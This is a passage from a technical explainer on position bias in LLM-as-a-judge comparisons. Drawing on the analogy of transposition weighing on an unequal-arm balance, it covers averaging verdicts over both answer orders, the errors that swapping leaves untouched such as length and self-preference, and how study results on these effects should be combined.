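For example, if a judge ignores the answers half of the time and picks the first slot, and otherwise picks X 60% of the time, X wins 80% of comparisons when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. These figures are close to the earlier judge's 81.8% and 33.3%, and the underlying preference is again 60%. But the geometric mean of the odds now gives 56.7%, and the average of the probabilities gives 55%. *OSCAR* notes that Bugakova and colleagues proposed a mixture of this general kind in 2019 to model biased crowdworkers.

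This judge considers the answers in half of the comparisons, so the correct calculation is to divide 30% by one half, which gives 60%. The choice of formula depends on how the position effect works, just as the choice between the two means on a balance depends on whether the fault is in a pan or in the arms. An operator can find the fault in a balance by inspecting it, but working out how a judge's position effect works requires evidence from many pairs.

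The verdicts in *BayesJudge* suggest that a constant b is too simple. The judges ran at a temperature of zero, a setting at which a language model picks its most probable words instead of choosing at random. If GPT-4o-mini had favoured the second slot by the same amount on every pair, with no randomness, the first slot could never have won in both orders. It did on 27 pairs, so either some randomness remained or the position effect varied between pairs.

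## What if the position effect depends on which answers are compared?

Swapping two answers cancels a judge's position effect if coming first helps both answers equally. The size of the effect can vary between pairs. A judge could favour the first answer slightly on poems and heavily on computer code, and the half-sum of the log-odds would still give its preference on each pair. If coming first helps one answer more than the other, for example because it helps only long answers, part of the position effect stays in the half-sum and looks like a preference for that answer.

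There is good evidence that position effects vary from task to task. There is much less evidence on whether they change when two answers trade places, because the two readings from a single pair aren't enough to detect such a change.

### The exact condition

The constant-effect model has one position term, b, for all pairs. To drop that assumption, let b(X,Y) be what the first slot adds to the log-odds of answer X when X comes first and Y second. Let b(Y,X) be what it adds to the log-odds of Y when Y comes first. As before, d is the preference for X without a position effect. The log-odds that X wins are then

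X first: L₁ = d + b(X,Y)

Y first: L₂ = d − b(Y,X)

and the half-sum and half-difference are

(L₁ + L₂)/2 = d + [b(X,Y) − b(Y,X)]/2

(L₁ − L₂)/2 = [b(X,Y) + b(Y,X)]/2

The half-sum equals d if and only if b(X,Y) = b(Y,X), meaning that exchanging the answers doesn't change the position effect. This condition applies to each pair separately, so the effect can be 0.2 for one pair and 2 for the next. A balance with unequal arms behaves this way, because its error varies with the total load but not with which weight is on the left.

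When the two advantages differ, the half-difference gives their average, and half of the gap between them ends up in the measured preference.

A judge that returns only verdicts requires the stronger assumption that b is the same for every pair, because estimating b from counts means pooling many pairs. Suppose all the answers are equally good, and b is +1 on half of the pairs and −1 on the other half. Each slot wins both times equally often, so the estimate of b is zero. Yet the judge reverses its verdict by picking the same slot twice on 61% of the pairs, compared with 50% for a judge with no position effect. In a model with a single b, the extra reversals would look like noise.

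### A bonus for long answers only

Suppose X is long, Y is short, and they are equally good. The judge adds 1 to the log-odds of the first answer, but only if that answer is the long one. With X first, the log-odds that X wins are 1, which is a 73% chance. With Y first, there is no bonus, so the log-odds are 0, which is a 50% chance. The average of the two log-odds is 0.5, so even after combining both orders, the long answer appears to win 62% of the time.

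Now suppose instead that the judge really prefers X by 0.5 and has a constant position effect of 0.5. The log-odds are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 with X first and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with Y first. These are the same two readings. Other combinations also produce them:

| Preference for X (d) | First-slot advantage of X | First-slot advantage of Y | X first | Y first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
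| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are three unknowns and only two readings, as on a balance with unequal arms and one pan heavier than the other. Running the judge more often in each order makes the two readings, the 1 and the 0, more precise but doesn't add a third.

One could define the judge's preference as the half-sum, because a judge always sees the answers in some order and nobody can observe a preference without a position effect. This definition works for describing the judge, but it doesn't show which answer is better. The answers in the example are equally good, and the long one still comes out ahead when both orders are combined.

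### Lifted weights

People who compare two things in sequence also make order errors, which psychologists studied long before AI judges existed. In the 1850s the German physicist Gustav Fechner lifted two weighted containers one after the other and judged which was heavier, repeating the comparison tens of thousands of times. The order of lifting shifted his judgements, an effect psychologists now call the time-order error. Fechner used each order equally often. He then converted the share of correct judgements in each order into a distance on the normal curve and averaged the distances, which is close to averaging log-odds.

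Later experimenters found that the time-order error depends on how strong the stimuli are. When both are strong, the second often seems stronger, and when both are weak, the first often does. In 1979 the Swedish psychologist Åke Hellström explained this with a model in which people blend each impression with a reference level built up from earlier experience. The blend differs between the first stimulus and the second, so the two receive unequal weight.

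Applied to an AI judge, the model would work as follows. Let X and Y now stand for the quality of the two answers, measured from the reference level, so that a poor answer has a negative value. The first answer has weight w₁, the second has weight w₂, and c is a constant lean towards the first slot. The log-odds that X wins are

X first: L₁ = w₁X − w₂Y + c

Y first: L₂ = w₂X − w₁Y − c

The half-sum is (w₁ + w₂)/2 × (X − Y), which depends only on the difference in quality. The half-difference is (w₁ − w₂)/2 × (X + Y) + c, which depends on the total quality. These are the equations of an unequal-arm balance, with w₁ and w₂ in place of the arm lengths.

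The table uses w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 1.2 and c = 0. In every row X is better than Y by 1.

| X | Y | X first | Y first | Half-sum | Half-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| −2 | −3 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

This judge favours the second slot when both answers are good and the first slot when both are poor. Swapping the answers still recovers the same preference each time, so a position effect can vary in size and even direction without changing the result.

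However, swapping cancels the position effect only if the weights depend on the slot alone. Suppose a long answer loses some of its influence when it comes first, because there is more text to keep track of, while a short one loses none. If the long answer has a weight of 0.6 in the first slot, every other weight is 1, and both answers have a quality of 2, the log-odds for the long answer are −0.8 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. The half-sum is −0.4, which gives the long answer about a 40% chance of being preferred, even though the two are equally good.

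The human ratings that researchers use to check judges may also have order effects. On every criterion except safety, the annotators whom Mikhailov and colleagues hired preferred answer A to answer B in 58% to 64% of the judgements that were not ties. The annotators may have favoured whichever answer was labelled A, or the models that supplied the A answers may have been better. Only one annotator rated each pair, so we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

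### Do close answers make the position effect stronger?

Shi and colleagues found that judges are more consistent when two answers differ more in quality, and concluded that the quality gap strongly affects position bias. The same pattern would appear if b were constant, or if there were noise and no position effect at all, so it doesn't show that b varies with the pair. The table shows how often two independent runs in opposite orders would name the same answer.

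| Preference (d) | Consistent if b = 0 | Consistent if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 39% |
| 1 | 61% | 50% |
| 2 | 79% | 71% |
| 3 | 91% | 87% |

Consistency more than doubles in the last column, even though the effect of being in the first slot is the same in every row. Likewise, a balance with a fixed fault would show more reversals when the loads are nearly equal.

The study's measure of the quality gap is also a problem, because every reversal moves the gap towards zero. Shi and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent and calculated the model's win rate, counting a tie or a reversal as half a win. The quality gap is the distance between this win rate and one half. They chose this measure to keep all the data, including pairs of similar quality that a win rate based only on consistent verdicts might miss.

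The gap equals the difference between consistent wins and consistent losses, divided by twice the number of pairs, so it can't exceed half the position consistency. If a judge is consistent on 40% of the pairs, the largest possible gap is 0.2, even if one model's answers are all far better. A gap of 0.4 requires a consistency of at least 80%. Some of the relationship between gap and consistency therefore follows from the arithmetic. A cleaner test would take the quality gap from human ratings or from questions with known answers.

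Swapping would still work even if closeness strengthens the position effect. A judge might default to the first slot only when it can't tell two answers apart. Its b would then depend on the size of the quality gap, which is the same in both orders.

The same study found that answer length had very little to do with position bias. This doesn't rule out a bonus for long answers, because the analysis used average lengths. In the failing example, the total length is the same in both orders, but it matters whether the longer answer comes first.

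### Variation between tasks, criteria and languages

Changes in the size and direction of the lean are better evidence against a constant b. The table shows the average lean of five judges on MT-Bench (general questions) and DevBench (software development tasks), the two benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used. The signs are reversed from the original so that a positive number means a lean toward the first slot, as in the position score.

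| Judge | MT-Bench | DevBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4 | −0.02 | +0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.18 | −0.75 |
| GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.12 |

Gemini 1.0 Pro clearly favoured the second slot on one benchmark but hardly at all on the other. Claude 3 Haiku's bias had the same direction on both, but was four times as strong on DevBench. However, the benchmarks differed in more than their tasks. Judges could call a tie only on DevBench, and the fixed opponent was Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench but a human on DevBench.

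*PRIMEAPE* makes a more controlled comparison because each judge rated the same two answers on five criteria in a single reply. Averaged over twelve judges, the position score was +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness.

A position score can also fall because the judges have stronger preferences, so the slot changes fewer of their choices. One way to check is to estimate b from how often each slot wins in both orders. If b is constant, the strength of the preferences cancels out of that estimate.

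| Group | Position score | First slot both times | Second slot both times | b from the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | +0.20 | 17.9% | 2.9% | 0.91 |
| Safety | +0.17 | 14.3% | 1.9% | 1.01 |
| Naturalness | +0.06 | 13.2% | 8.6% | 0.21 |
| English | +0.21 | 18.9% | 2.2% | 1.08 |
| Norwegian | +0.20 | 16.9% | 2.9% | 0.88 |
| Urdu | +0.11 | 11.5% | 2.2% | 0.83 |
| Hindi | +0.07 | 12.3% | 5.8% | 0.38 |

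The difference between relevance and naturalness remains, but Urdu and Norwegian are much more alike than their position scores suggest. The position effect was about equally strong in both languages. It changed fewer verdicts in Urdu because judges were more consistent there.

The values of b are rough because they pool twelve judges with different leans, and some judges may contribute more reversals on one criterion than on another. The test conditions also differed between languages. English had over a hundred extra questions, and older models wrote its answers. The judges' prompt was worded differently in Hindi and French than in the other five languages.

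Together, these results make a single b for all comparisons implausible, but they don't show that the swap fails. A judge can lean more on relevance than on naturalness and still give the same bonus to whichever answer comes first. Showing a failure would require evidence that the bonus depends on which answer receives it.

### The same judge in four studies

GPT-4o-mini appears in four studies of position effects, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in two of them. The studies use different scales. Xu and colleagues give the position term in log-odds, *BayesJudge* gives half of that term, and *PRIMEAPE* gives a position score. All three use positive values for a preference for the first slot, unlike Shi and colleagues. The table converts the results to log-odds, using the shares of double wins for *PRIMEAPE*. The percentages show how often the answer in the first slot would win if both answers were equally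 good.

| Study | Material | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Chat answers and summaries, seven languages | +0.60 (64%) | Not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | Answers built from true and false statements | −0.84 (30%) | +0.05 (51%) |
| *BayesJudge* | Summaries of news articles | −1.14 (24%) | −4.70 (1%) |
| Yagubyan | 29 tasks in ten categories | Unclear | Not tested |

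Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favours the first position, citing answer A's wins in most of the runs on 21 of the 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all the A answers and GPT-4o wrote the B answers, so the judge may have preferred its own work, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The order of the answers also changed at random between runs, so a bias towards one position should not have helped either answer much.

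The other three results for GPT-4o-mini still disagree about the direction. Differences in scale can't explain that, since converting a number to another scale doesn't change its sign. The prompts are a more likely reason. *BayesJudge* asked for only a single letter, *PRIMEAPE* asked for five separate verdicts, and Xu and colleagues didn't allow ties. The material also differed, so the studies can't show how much each factor contributed.

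The gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 is even larger. The figure of −4.70 is imprecise, but the model clearly has a strong bias towards the second slot.

Because of these disagreements, a published position term can't reliably correct the result of running a judge in only one order. Subtracting the −0.84 from Xu and colleagues in a comparison where GPT-4o-mini's true lean was +0.60 would increase the error from 0.60 to 1.44. For two equally good answers, the estimated preference for the first would then be 81% instead of 64%. Running both orders avoids this because it measures the effect on the pair being compared.

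### How a judge reads the second answer

A load in one pan of a balance pulls equally hard whatever is in the other pan, but a language model processes the second answer in a prompt in the context of the first.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, traced position bias to two parts of the usual model design. One is causal attention. Attention is the step in which a model uses other words to interpret the current one, and "causal" means that it can use only earlier words. The model can therefore use the first answer to interpret the second, but not the reverse. The other part is position encoding, which gives the position of each word. The remaining steps process a word the same way wherever it appears.

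Causal attention and position encoding can bias a model in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues gave a small Llama model a question with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through the list. They compared normal runs with runs that blocked attention between documents. The results suggested that causal attention tends to favour distant text, while the most common position encoding favours nearby text. The net bias could therefore depend on answer length, which might help explain why the favoured position differs between studies.

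Causal attention is another reason to doubt that b(X,Y) equals b(Y,X), because b(X,Y) depends on how the model reads Y after X, and b(Y,X) on how it reads X after Y. Suppose X works through a calculation correctly and Y contains a slip. A model that has just processed X may detect the slip when it reads Y. In the other order, it reads the slip before it has seen the correct calculation. It can still look back at both answers before giving a verdict, so the difference between the two bonuses may be small.

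Wang and colleagues also proposed a remedy called PINE, which changes the model's calculations without retraining it. PINE lets each answer draw on the other, while words within an answer still draw only on earlier ones. It then replaces the prompt's order with one based on how strongly the answers relate to each other, calculated without position information. The researchers proved that the order of the answers no longer affects the output if both changes apply throughout the model. PINE raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on pairs of answers to reasoning problems.

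A judge that uses PINE gives the same log-odds in both orders, so it doesn't need a swap. But those log-odds can still be wrong. In early trials, Wang and colleagues added up the attention scores over all the words of a text, which turned the position bias into a bias related to length, so they switched to an average per word. PINE also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a judge as an online service generally don't give.

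### A test with three answers

A researcher can't detect an unequal bonus from one pair of answers, but sometimes can by comparing three. If each answer has a single score, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the preferences for X over Y and for Y over Z must add up to the preference for X over Z. The researcher can calculate the half-sum for each pair and check whether they add up this way, much as a laboratory uses residuals to test a mass comparator.

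Suppose X is long, Y is medium and Z is short, all three are equally good, and a judge adds 1 to the longer answer's log-odds whenever it comes first. Each half-sum is then 0.5 in favour of the longer answer. Adding the half-sums for X against Y and Y against Z gives 1, but comparing X and Z directly gives only 0.5, and this mismatch shows that something is wrong.

A set of n answers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs but only n − 1 independent score differences, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 checks. Three answers allow one check, four allow three and ten allow 36.

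The test may not detect the bonus. If the bonus is proportional to the difference in length, the half-sums for X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z might be 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the first two add up to the third. They also add up if Y and Z are equally short, since the half-sums are then 0.5, 0 and 0.5. In both cases the bonus has the same effect as extra quality in the long answer, so no number of further comparisons between the same answers will expose it. Position errors on a comparator can go undetected in the same way when each weight stays in its own position.

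If the half-differences are 0.5 for pairs of unequal length and 0 for pairs of equal length, the position effect is related to length. But the bonus could go only to the long answer or to whichever answer comes first.

A failed check is ambiguous too. It can result from random variation or from averaging probabilities instead of log-odds. It can also result from preferences that don't fit a single score, for instance if the judge weighs accuracy most in one comparison and style in the next.

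### Judges that prefer in circles

The most obvious failure is a cycle, in which a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Preferences are non-transitive if they break the rule that when X beats Y and Y beats Z, X also beats Z. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences among answers to questions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often they beat a fixed opponent. They ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the probabilities.

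Violations remained after averaging. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they occurred on 4.0% of the questions when the three models were far apart in ability and on 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, they occurred on 20.9% to 22.9% of the questions in every case. Deciding each of the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's averaged preferences were not much more consistent than chance.

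A position effect that stays the same when the answers are swapped can't cause these cycles on its own. Averaging the two orders leaves the same answer ahead, so if each answer has a single score, the three results would still fit a single ranking. The cycles could involve a bonus that depends on which answer comes first, noise, or circular preferences. The increase among similar models doesn't show which explanation is right, because noise also produces more cycles when the answers are close.

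Xu, Ruis and colleagues also measured milder violations by predicting each preference from the other two. For GPT-4-Turbo, the mismatch grew from 0.112 for models far apart to 0.143 for similar ones, where zero means perfect agreement. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 throughout. Because they averaged probabilities, a small part of the mismatch would appear even if the position effect were constant. They concluded that position bias contributes significantly to non-transitivity but is not its only cause.

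The violations largely disappeared when Xu, Ruis and colleagues combined all the questions. They found no cycles among the 20 models they compared, although some appeared when they ran each comparison only once, in a random order. The ranking still depended on the opponent. One version of GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4-Turbo when both faced Llama-3-70B, and below it when both faced Claude 3 Opus.

To solve this, they compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. Using many opponents reduces the influence of any one inconsistent comparison. But it can't remove a bonus that behaves like extra quality, because the fitted scores include that bonus.

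## Which errors does a swap leave untouched?

A swap can cancel the position effect completely and still give a wrong result, because it removes only errors caused by position, such as those from unequal balance arms or a judge's preference for one slot. An error that belongs to one of the items moves with it and distorts both readings in the same way. For example, an inaccurate weight is off by the same amount in either pan, and a judge that prefers long answers favours them in either slot.

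To find such an error, someone has to change the item or its surroundings, or compare it with something whose value they already know.

### False weights

Suppose a trader's 1 kg weight has a mass of only 990 g. It balances 990 g of tea in either pan, so a customer who asks the trader to swap the weight and the tea will see the beam come level both times and still get 10 g too little.

In the formula for transposition weighing, A = B + K(O₁ − O₂)/2, B is the value of the standard weight. The exchange improves only the second term, so any error in B causes an equal error in A. The National Bureau of Standards therefore has operators add a correction for the standard, known from an earlier calibration, and add the standard's uncertainty to that of the result.

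Comparing two standards shows whether they differ, but not which one is wrong. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a single metal cylinder kept near Paris. According to NIST, most of the cylinder's official copies became heavier relative to it, by about 50 micrograms on average over 100 years. The copies may have gained mass, the cylinder may have lost it, or, most likely, both happened. Weighing the cylinders against each other couldn't show which of these had happened.

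### Buoyancy

Air pushes up on an object with a force equal to the weight of the air the object displaces. A litre of air has a mass of about 1.2 g. One kilogram of a material as dense as water fills a litre, so it appears about 1.2 g lighter in air. One kilogram of steel, with a density of 8 g/cm³, fills only an eighth of a litre and appears about 0.15 g lighter. On a balance, the less dense material therefore seems about 1.05 g lighter than the steel, although their masses are equal.

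In a smaller example from *Applying air buoyancy corrections* (2007), a laboratory procedure, a sample with the density of water reads 100.00000 g against steel weights but has a mass of 100.10524 g.

The table shows what happens when an operator weighs the 1 kg object in each pan. In the second row, the left arm is 200.1 mm long and the right arm is 200.0 mm.

| Balance | Object on left (g) | Object on right (g) | Geometric mean (g) |
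|---|---|---|---|
| Equal arms | 998.95 | 998.95 | 998.95 |
| Unequal arms | 999.45 | 998.45 | 998.95 |

Swapping removes the half-gram error caused by unequal arms but leaves the one-gram buoyancy error. On a balance with equal arms, the two readings agree, but both still contain the buoyancy error.

NIST's *Recommended Standard Operating Procedure for Applying Air Buoyancy Corrections* (2019) gives the error as air density multiplied by the difference in volume between the object and the standard. It describes uncorrected buoyancy as often the largest source of error in mass measurement. Weighing again the next day is unlikely to expose the error, because air density usually varies by no more than 3% from day to day. A 3% change would shift the reading in this example by about 0.03 g.

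An operator can calculate the correction from the two volumes and the temperature, pressure and humidity of the air. The National Bureau of Standards also recommends choosing standards with nearly the same density as the weights being tested. Both loads then displace about the same amount of air, so little error remains.

Changing the air would expose the error too. One of NIST's examples is a laboratory well above sea level, where a litre of air has a mass of only 0.956 g. The same object would read about 999.16 g there. Its mass hasn't changed, so the extra 0.21 g must come from buoyancy, and extending the trend to no air at all gives the correct 1,000 g. (Smith's remark that a 1-pound weight balances the same amount of goods on a mountain top is therefore exact only if the goods are as dense as the weight.)

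### Preferences that travel with the answer

An AI judge may prefer long answers, neat formatting, or answers from its own model family. Xu and colleagues, who measured the position terms of fifteen judges, also gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same content in different styles. It chose the more elaborate wording in every pair that differed in elaboration, and the answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, in every pair that differed in format. Obvious padding counted against an answer, so the judge was responding to apparent substance, not to length alone.

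Suppose answer X is elaborate and Y is terse. Let d be how much better X really is, c what elaboration adds to an answer's log-odds, and b what the first slot adds. The log-odds that X wins are

X first: L₁ = d + c + b

X second: L₂ = d + c − b

The half-difference is still b, but the half-sum is d + c, so swapping the answers removes the position effect but leaves the preference for elaboration mixed with the difference in quality.

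Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters on their sets of 30 answers about the Moon. Each answer contained six statements, and exactly five answers in each set had no false statements. In about half of the answers, every statement came with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no information. The researchers counted how many of the five correct answers appeared in a judge's top five.

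Five fairly cheap judges that favoured elaboration found 61% of the best answers on average. Taking a majority vote over both orders, the usual remedy for position bias, also gave 61%. Stronger judges did better. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, for example, found all the best answers without any correction in the few sets they judged.

### Why more comparisons don't help

Xu and colleagues proved that no number of comparisons can separate c from quality. If the quality score of every elaborate answer rises by some amount and c falls by the same amount, the model predicts exactly the same verdicts as before. Comparisons between two elaborate answers stay the same because both scores rose equally, and comparisons between two terse answers don't involve c. When an elaborate answer is compared with a terse one, the rise in quality and the fall in c cancel.

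For example, if an elaborate answer beats a terse one with log-odds of 1 after combining both orders, all of these explanations fit:

| Effect of elaboration (c) | Quality of elaborate answer | Quality of terse answer | Predicted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row the elaborate answer is better, and in the last row it is worse. The proof applies to any feature that stays with an answer, including its formatting and the model that wrote it. It doesn't apply to position, because each answer appears in both slots, like a weight that moves between positions on a comparator.

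To check this on real verdicts, Xu and colleagues fixed c at different values, found the quality scores that best fitted the verdicts for each value, and compared the fits. They used four small judges and sets of 16 to 80 answers. In all 48 sets, every value of c fitted equally well. Even the largest sets, with 6,320 comparisons compared with 240 in the smallest, contained no information about c.

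### When a correction helps and when it does harm

A statistical model can still estimate c, but the estimate depends on an assumption. The model Xu and colleagues studied assumes that quality is unrelated to elaboration. If elaborate answers score higher on average, the model treats the excess as bias and removes most of it.

On the answers about the Moon, this raised the share of best answers found from 61% to 85%. The assumption was correct there because the researchers had assigned the elaborate style independently of quality. (The gain was statistically significant for the two judges with ten sets of answers, and the other three had too few sets for a meaningful test.)

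The same correction made results worse on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. People tended to give longer summaries higher scores, so length was a real sign of quality. Correcting for length reduced the share of best summaries found from 52% to 43%, averaged over 20 articles. On Nectar, a collection of answers ranked by GPT-4, the share of best answers found fell from 58% to 52%. But GPT-4 also tends to reward detail, so Nectar's rankings may contain the preference that the correction removes.

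LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs with human verdicts, includes pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive. In one group of these, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, and people chose it 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where the judge and people chose the longer answer about equally often, the correction made almost no difference. The correction used the human verdicts to estimate how much weight to give length, so it doesn't contradict the proof.

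In simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the judge's bias and the number of answers. Xu and colleagues advise against using this point as a threshold, and a researcher usually couldn't calculate the correlation anyway without knowing the quality of the answers.

### Writing the same content in two styles

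Xu and colleagues tested one remedy, which is to write each answer twice, once tersely and once elaborately, and assume that both versions have the same quality. When the judge compares the two versions, d is therefore zero. The log-odds that the elaborate version wins are c + b when it comes first and c − b when it comes second. Half the sum of these is c, the preference for elaboration, and half the difference is b, the position effect, so swapping the versions measures the two separately.

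This is like weighing an object in dense air and again in thin air. The mass stays the same while the buoyancy changes, so the difference between the readings shows the size of the error.

The verdicts contained information about c only when the researchers assumed that the two versions share one quality score. Under that assumption, just eight pieces of content in two styles made the best estimate of c about 49,000 times as likely as the worst value within one unit of that estimate. With 40 pieces of content, the evidence was 16 times stronger on a logarithmic scale.

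The method requires control over how the answers are written, which a researcher comparing finished answers from different models may not have. It also assumes that the rewrite changes only style. If an explanation makes an answer clearer, c will include some real quality.

### Using a few trusted labels

The other remedy uses a small set of pairs that people or a stronger judge have already labelled with the right verdict. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if the corrected scores agreed with these labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores did. They tested this on 60 sets of answers with five judges, drawing the labels 100 times for each set.

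| Trusted labels | Helpful corrections applied | Harmful corrections applied, in 6,000 decisions | Best answers found where correction helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 70% |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 73% |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 76% |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 74% |

The test almost never allowed a harmful correction, but it blocked many helpful ones. Always applying the correction would have found 85% of the best answers in the sets where it helps. The results with no harmful corrections are limited evidence of safety, because the 6,000 decisions came from only 60 sets. Xu and colleagues calculate that harmful corrections could still occur in up to 6% of sets.

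Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons. A researcher can reuse the decision for later sets of answers to the same kind of task. Spread over 100 sets, the labels add about a tenth to the cost of the cheap judge's comparisons.

Trusted labels work much like a known weight, because both bring in a value from outside the instrument. A known weight, however, shows the size of the error, while this test only decides whether to apply a correction. (Other methods use human preferences to adjust a judge's scores directly, as *DIAL* does.)

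The known weight also has to resemble the load. Calibrating a balance with steel weights doesn't reveal the buoyancy error for a material with the density of water. Similarly, labels for factual answers don't show whether length is a sign of quality in summaries, so a new kind of task needs new labels.

The labels themselves can be wrong. If they come from a stronger judge that also favours elaborate answers, the cheap judge's bias will look like good judgement. In the same way, a false standard weight passes on its error to the weights checked against it.

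### Length and self-preference

Mikhailov and colleagues measured these preferences in *PRIMEAPE* by comparing judges' verdicts with human ones. They averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders, so a constant bias towards one position can't explain the results.

On average, the judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than people did, and GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap, at 11.3 percentage points. For overall quality, the average gap was close to zero when the two answers differed in length by less than 25%, and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Similarly, a balance's buoyancy error disappears when the loads have equal volumes.

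Longer answers also tend to have different content, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length. People often prefer longer answers for good reasons, so the gap between the judges' preference and people's is more informative than the judges' 64.9% alone. But when people rated two answers as equal and the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time.

Self-preference is harder to measure, since a judge may rate its own family's answers highly simply because they are good. Mikhailov and colleagues calculated how much more each judge favoured a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. This removes any overrating that all the judges share.

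Self-preference was 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a related model. The largest was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. Family membership doesn't explain all of these results, though. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but rated GPT-4's answers 7.0 points lower than expected, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, at more than 5 points on average, and weakest for safety, at 1.7.

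### Errors that judges share

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues compared the five best judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 between judges but only 0.28 between judges and people. When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall.

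In 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges agreed on a verdict that differed from the human annotator's. In more than half of these cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. A majority vote of the five matched the human verdict 68.2% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone (68.8%). Choosing judges from different companies may not help much either, since judges from the same family agreed with each other barely more often than unrelated judges did.

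Five balances would similarly agree on a wrong result if their operators all used copies of one false weight. However, only one person rated each pair in *PRIMEAPE*, so the judges may have been right and the annotator wrong in some of the cases counted as shared errors.

### Consistent but wrong

The same study makes it possible to compare consistency with accuracy, which is how often a judge's verdict matches the human one. The last two rows of the table describe simple rules that ignore the answers.

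| Judge or rule | Same verdict in both orders | Matches the human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 46.6% |
| Always call a tie | 100% | 47.7% |
| Always give the most common human verdict for that language and criterion | 100% | 66.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4, the most consistent judge, agreed with people less often than GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 did. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than the rule in the last row, mainly because people called many ties and the judges called far fewer.

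Agreement between the two orders shows only that the verdict didn't depend on the slot, not that it is correct. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If a judge is consistent on 87.4% of pairs, at least half of its verdicts on the other 12.6% must be wrong, so its accuracy over both orders can't exceed 93.7%. But consistency sets no lower limit on accuracy. A judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, and wrong every time the shorter answer was better.

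## How should the two orders be run and combined?

To estimate how often one model beats another, a researcher can usually run each pair of answers once, putting each model first in half of the pairs. The researcher must run both orders to find out which verdicts depend on position, but this often gives a less precise win rate for the same number of runs. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, or fitting a statistical model with an order term, recovers the judge's preference if the position effect is constant. Simpler ways of combining the orders understate or exaggerate the preference.

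### One set of verdicts, six results

The judge from the earlier example prefers X 60% of the time and triples the odds of the first slot. If X and Y are now two models that answer the same 100 questions, X still wins in both orders on about 27 questions and Y on about 12. The answer in the first slot wins both times on about 55, and the answer in the second slot on about 6.

| Method | Runs | Result for X | What it shows about position |
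|---|---|---|---|
| One order per question, chosen at random | 100 | 57.5% on average | Average lean only |
| Both orders, conflicts scored as ties | 200 | 57.5% | Number of conflicts |
| Both orders, conflicts discarded | 200 | 69% | Number of conflicts |
| Mean of the two probabilities | 200 | 57.6% | Effect on each question |
| Mean of the two log-odds | 200 | 60% | Effect on each question |
| Fitted model with an order term | 200 | 60% | One effect for all questions |

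A single fixed order would be much worse than any of these, since X wins 82% of the time in the first slot and 33% in the second. Choosing the order at random removes this error from the average, but the verdict on any one question still depends partly on which order is drawn.

Scoring conflicts as ties gives the same win rate as a random order, because in each conflict X wins one order and loses the other. It therefore shrinks the preference just as averaging the probabilities does. It also hides which slot the conflicts favored. A record of 27 wins, 61 ties and 12 losses would look the same if the second slot had won most of the 61. Nor does the record separate conflicts from pairs that the judge called a tie.

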